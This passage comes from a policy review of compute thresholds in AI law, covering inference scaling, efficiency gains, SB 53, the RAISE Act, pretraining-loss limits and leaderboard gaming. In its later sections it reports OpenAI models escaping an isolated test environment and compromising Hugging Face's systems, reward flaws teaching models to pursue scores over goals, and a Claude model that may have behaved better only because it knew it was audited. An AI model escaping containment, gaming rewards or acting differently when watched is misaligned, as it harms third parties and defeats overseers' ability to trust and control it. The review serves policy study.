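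Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators convert the extra inference into equivalent training compute and add it to the total. If a developer ran the model in the example with 10^14 operations instead of 10^11, the thousandfold increase would count as a hundredfold increase in training compute. (Their own illustration uses 10^15, a ten-thousandfold increase that they count as a thousandfold.) The total would rise from 10^24 to 10^26, well over the EU threshold. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) supports the general idea, calling it "prudent" to include inference in any measure of performance.

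Pistillo and Villalobos have two doubts about their own proposal. Heavy inference makes every answer more expensive, so evading a threshold this way may not be worthwhile for a company with many customers, but it may well be for someone who needs only a few very good answers, which fits a person planning an attack better than a business. They also question whether regulators could enforce the proposal, because at the exchange rates for mathematics and code, they would have to watch models trained with as little as 10^22 operations, and hundreds of models already exceed 10^23.

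A company could keep a large teacher model unreleased and sell only the student distilled from it. To address this, they suggest covering any student whose teacher crossed the threshold, or applying a threshold ten times lower to distilled models.

### Inference at deployment and inference during training

Ord distinguishes two uses of inference compute that have different consequences for regulators. A company can use it at deployment to give a customer a better answer, or during training by having a model work for a long time on many problems and then training a model on the results.

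Spending at deployment weakens the link between a model's training total and what it can do. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord's first version of the argument, offers a rule of thumb:

effective powers of ten = powers of ten of pre-training + 0.7 × powers of ten of extra inference

A model trained with 10^24 operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute comes out at 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, nearly the level of a model trained with 10^27. Pistillo and Villalobos expect smaller gains on most tasks, levelling off at about a hundredfold. Ord acknowledges such plateaus but expects developers to keep pushing them back. OpenAI's o3 had already used 10,000 times as much compute on a test of abstract puzzles as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

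Ord sees a problem with adding this inference to the legal total. Existing thresholds regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects", and a model's training total is the same whoever runs it. Inference varies with each customer and question, so the same model could be above or below the threshold depending on its use. He suggests instead covering models with more than 10^26 operations of pre-training, plus those above perhaps 10^24 whose later training prepares them for heavy inference. The rule would then still depend on the model rather than its use. But once most developers give their models such training, the extra condition would exclude very few models, and the threshold would in effect be 10^24.

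Inference during training is easier to count, since Recital 111 includes synthetic data generation in training compute. The danger for regulators is that companies could use it in secret. Ord's precedent for this use of inference is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing itself. At each stage the program searched through thousands of continuations to find better moves than its network would have picked without searching, and DeepMind then trained the network to pick those moves directly. After 40 days the network was rated 3,055 without search, about the level of a human professional, and 5,185 with it. Ord thinks it is far from clear that the same cycle would work for language models. If it did, a company could make its internal models much stronger before any outsider knew, because on his reading the EU's threshold requires oversight only when a provider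 places a model on the European market.

He softened his verdict during 2025. In the February version, he warned that rapid growth of inference at deployment would "derail" governance by training thresholds. In GovAI's October edition, he wrote that this growth would "potentially undermine" such governance, and added that regulators need not abandon thresholds, since models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from inference and will probably still include the most capable ones. The milder wording fits the evidence better, because extra inference makes the threshold a worse guide to what models below it can do but gives regulators no reason to stop examining the models above it.

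The technology for regulating inference directly is more developed than the law. Ansari's survey *Beyond Training* (September 2026) rates twenty possible mechanisms, such as counting the tokens each request uses, limiting a customer's rate of use and shutting down a running system. Major AI providers already use the technology behind fifteen of them in their commercial services. However, these mechanisms depend on the provider's cooperation, and none would be adequate against a capable state that ran the model itself.

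Ansari also compares the AI Act, the revoked American order and Britain's non-statutory code of practice, and finds that all three use training compute as the trigger and none attaches an obligation to inference. The comparison omits American state laws, and its conclusion is slightly too strong for the EU. Ord points out that the EU's code of practice for the most advanced models requires developers to account for inference compute. But that requirement applies only to models that the Act already classes as posing systemic risk. It does not cover a model below the training threshold, however much inference its users buy, unless the Commission designates the model individually.

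## New evidence and revised laws, 2025 to December 2026

A static compute threshold can cover more models than a regulator can examine and can miss dangerous models that took little compute to train. Evidence on both problems has improved a good deal since 2025, and American legislators have begun to combine compute with a second test.

### Too many models

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Iyngkarran Kumar of the University of Edinburgh and Sam Manning of GovAI forecast how many models will exceed the thresholds by the end of 2028. Their median forecasts are 165 models above 10^25 operations (90 percent interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148). When they wrote in April 2025, the counts were about 30 and 2.

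They reach these numbers in four steps:

1. They project all the compute used for AI, which grows about 4.1-fold a year. This rate averages historical growth of 6.3-fold and another analyst's forecast of 3.4-fold, with three times as much weight on the forecast.
2. They assume that 40 percent of it goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in the two years after that. The rest goes into experiments and running models.
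3. They draw the largest run's share of training compute at random from a range based on past years. GPT-3, for example, took 46 percent of the 2020 total.
4. They divide compute among models of different sizes by a pattern that held from 2017 to 2023, in which models ten times as large receive, as a group, about ten times as much compute.

Most of the result follows from the last step. Ten times the compute trains the same number of models if each model needs ten times as much. Each tenfold band of training compute below the largest run therefore contains about the same number of models, say 15. If the largest run is 10^27 operations, there are two such bands above a threshold of 10^25, so about 30 new models exceed it that year. Once the largest run reaches 10^28, there are three bands and about 45 models.

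A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run always has one band above it. For that rule, the full forecast gives a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with an interval of 6 to 35. This supports Hooker's view that a dynamic threshold, at least one based on compute, would keep a regulator's workload fairly steady, but it doesn't show that the threshold would capture the right models.

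The forecast is based on a selection of 296 notable models that leaves out many smaller ones. It counts some models that the laws would not cover, such as those available only in China, and omits companies that modify other developers' models. It also assumes that developers will keep using most of their training compute for very large runs.

### The same capability for less compute

Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), put gains in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year, which means that a developer needs about a sixth as much compute each year to reach the same capability. Other estimates run from about 3-fold to 60-fold. If the yearly gain is g, the time until a capability needs only a tenth of the compute is

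months = 12 × log(10) / log(g)

The European Union's legislators agreed on their Act in December 2023, so three years of gains at a constant rate would have had these effects:

| Yearly gain | Time for 10^26 to become 10^25 | Compute needed in December 2026 for what took 10^25 in December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 4.6 × 10^19 |

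The bottom right figure is not credible, since 10^19 operations is only enough for a very small experiment. A 60-fold gain might be real for some tasks or for a short time, but it can't have continued for three years. Even the threefold rate is fast enough to make a threshold out of date within one parliamentary term.

Patel and Han (2026) estimate slower progress in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains multiply to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given score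 falls tenfold in 44 months. The large share due to data fits Hooker's argument that data quality can make up for a lack of size.

Small experiments probably understate the gains at the frontier. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help little in small training runs but much more in large ones. This is somewhat reassuring for regulators. If the best methods work mainly at large scale, a developer with 10^23 operations gains less from them than the leading laboratories do, and the sixfold row in the table overstates how far capable models have fallen below the thresholds.

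### Claude models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations, and many had used considerably less. Outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, relays McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes post-training as well as the main training run.

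On the same day, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one training run, even without limiting the speed of its research. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

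This is the best evidence so far for Hooker's central claim. Anthropic uses its own models as evidence against the 10^26 threshold, and IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that McCandlish expects a lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals. Anthropic does benefit from the disclosure, which advertises its efficient training.

Anthropic has not published a compute total for each model. A reply to backslashN points out that, under the wording, the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26. If they did, the threshold still catches the strongest models but misses some just behind them; otherwise, it misses the frontier altogether. The other large laboratories also keep their totals secret, so outsiders can't check whether Anthropic is unusual.

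Hooker had returned to the subject a year earlier in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (December 2025), where she argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing fast. By then she had left Cohere and co-founded Adaption Labs, a start-up betting on adaptable systems rather than ever larger ones. Anthropic's figures support her argument about single training runs, but Kaplan's remark about research suggests that "death" is the wrong word. If laboratories now spread their compute over many experiments, a company's total compute may indicate its progress better than the size of its largest run.

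Anthropic called a threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point when it supported California's law in 2025. Since June 2026, it has proposed 10^25 for large developers. Based on Kumar and Manning's median estimates, this change would roughly double the number of models covered by the end of 2028. Efficiency gains would also offset the tenfold reduction sooner than its size suggests. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, a developer could use 10^25 operations in 2027 to match a model that took 6 × 10^25 in 2026.

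McCandlish's example of a gap is an incident at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI's models broke out of their isolated environment during a test of hacking ability and compromised Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to attack the company. McCandlish blames reliance on the 10^26 threshold for leaving the incident outside regulation. Herbosch (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it was reportable in Europe. In California, a lower threshold might not have made it reportable, because the state's law as passed in 2025 counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury.

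### What the laws now require

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had set the first American compute threshold, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The AI Diffusion Framework, a federal rule from the last days of the Biden administration, had used 10^26 operations to identify models for export controls. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule, which left compute thresholds to the states.

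The European Commission kept the 10^25 threshold when it issued guidelines on general-purpose models in July 2025, but it added two compute tests. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. The second test exempts thousands of businesses that make small adjustments. It also misses improvements like Toolformer, which take far less than a third of the original compute.

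Governor Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) after vetoing the 2024 bill. The report favoured training compute over other measures of cost, but recommended that legislators combine it with other metrics and be able to replace the metric itself, not only the threshold value. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025.

SB 53 places duties on "frontier developers", defined as those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, together with its affiliates. All frontier developers must protect whistleblowers and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they must also report serious incidents within 15 days, or within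 24 hours if danger is imminent. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and tell the state how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach and also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

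| | Compute threshold | Revenue test | Who has the duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | The provider of each model above the threshold |
| SB 53, basic duties | 10^26 | None | Any developer of a model above the threshold |
| SB 53, full duties | 10^26 | Over $500 million | Large developers of such models |
| RAISE Act | 10^26 | Over $500 million | Large developers of such models |

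Because the full duties depend on both tests, a rich company can avoid them if it trains efficiently enough. SB 53 doesn't cover a developer that earns $10 billion a year if its best model took 9 × 10^25 operations. If the same developer had once trained a model above the compute threshold, it would need a safety framework, but it could still release the efficient model without the report the law requires for frontier models. Anthropic may well be in this second position.

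However, the revenue test weakens one of Heim and Koessler's arguments against lowering the compute threshold, because it directly spares start-ups and universities. California could lower its threshold to 10^25 without placing the full duties on any small developer, though more small developers would have the basic duties. But the test also exempts a small company with a dangerous model from the full duties, however much compute it uses. The California Legislature recognized this in *California SB 53* (2025), which includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

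A misplaced threshold would matter less in California, New York and Illinois than in Europe. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these states' laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The public would therefore mostly lose information if a threshold were set in the wrong place.

Newsom's office recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing during and after training, and power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors. If adopted, these proposals would make any remaining threshold matter much more. Even if they are not adopted, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions of "frontier model" and the two classes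 of developer by 1 January 2027 and every year after that (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*).

### Pretraining loss as a limit

If compute is a poor measure because algorithms keep improving, a regulator could measure what pretraining achieves instead of what goes into it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed this kind of measure to other developers in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. He suggests using pretraining loss, the prediction error that scaling laws describe, which researchers also express as "perplexity". Developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

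Pretraining loss sums up broad ability in one number, doesn't hit a ceiling as benchmarks do, and can be measured before reinforcement learning begins. It also reflects improvements in algorithms or data that a count of operations misses. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A compute threshold would not have shown this acceleration.

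Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but a bad basis for a limit, mainly because it leaves out reinforcement learning. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of his post, gives the figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
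|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A pretraining loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had the same loss, even though their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Counting only pretraining compute causes the same problem, but a compute total can include reinforcement learning, as the EU's does, while pretraining loss by definition can't.

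Developers could also make their loss look worse than it is while giving up almost nothing. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a laboratory could change how it ends the main training run, or use a different training objective, and recover the ability later. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly but be almost as useful. A company that wanted to lower its capability score, by contrast, would have to sell a worse product or cheat on the test.

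Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pre-training alone would encourage laboratories to put more reinforcement learning on top of smaller models, which he suspects is more dangerous. Flaws in the reward can teach a model to pursue high scores instead of the intended goal. In automated audits of four recent Claude models, the measure of misaligned behaviour fell as the underlying model grew, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Four models are weak evidence, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it was being audited. OpenAI's concern that models with lower loss can do more reasoning without writing it down is an argument for limiting pre-training.

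Pachocki concedes several of these problems, including the difficulty of comparing losses between laboratories. Published losses can differ widely even when models have similar capability scores. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's own code and a capability score of 176.4, while Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 in Anthropic's chart and a score of 179.4. A law based on loss would need to test every model on the same secret text and adjust for differences in how models divide text. Even then, regulators couldn't use loss instead of compute to decide before training which models to examine, because loss is only known once training is under way.

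Larsen and colleagues would accept a limit on loss as one part of a larger scheme. Kaplan wants to keep it as an early warning, alongside capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working within the laboratories would check the results. This combination is close to the index of several measures that Hooker proposed in 2024, but much of the combination would apply to unreleased models.

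### Rankings that developers can influence

An index that ranks models needs scores that reflect what the models can do, and Hooker has since helped to show how hard such scores are to get. She co-wrote *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) with Singh, Nan and colleagues. The paper examines Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models using votes from visitors, who compare answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one.

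Singh and colleagues found that a few large companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would be about two standard deviations too high. The large companies also received far more data from the site. By the study's estimate, Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of it, while 83 open models shared less than a third. In one experiment, training on such data raised a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The site's operators disputed some of the study's figures.

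Companies try to score well on public rankings, but they would have a reason to score badly if regulators used a ranking to choose which models to audit. Instead of publishing the best of 27 results, a company might submit the worst. A relative rule such as Hooker's top 5 percent has another weakness, because each model's position depends on all the others. A company that inflated its score for publicity could push a more dangerous model out of the audited group, even if that model's developer did nothing. To prevent this, a regulator would have to run the tests itself, on questions no developer had seen, and score every version that a developer submitted.
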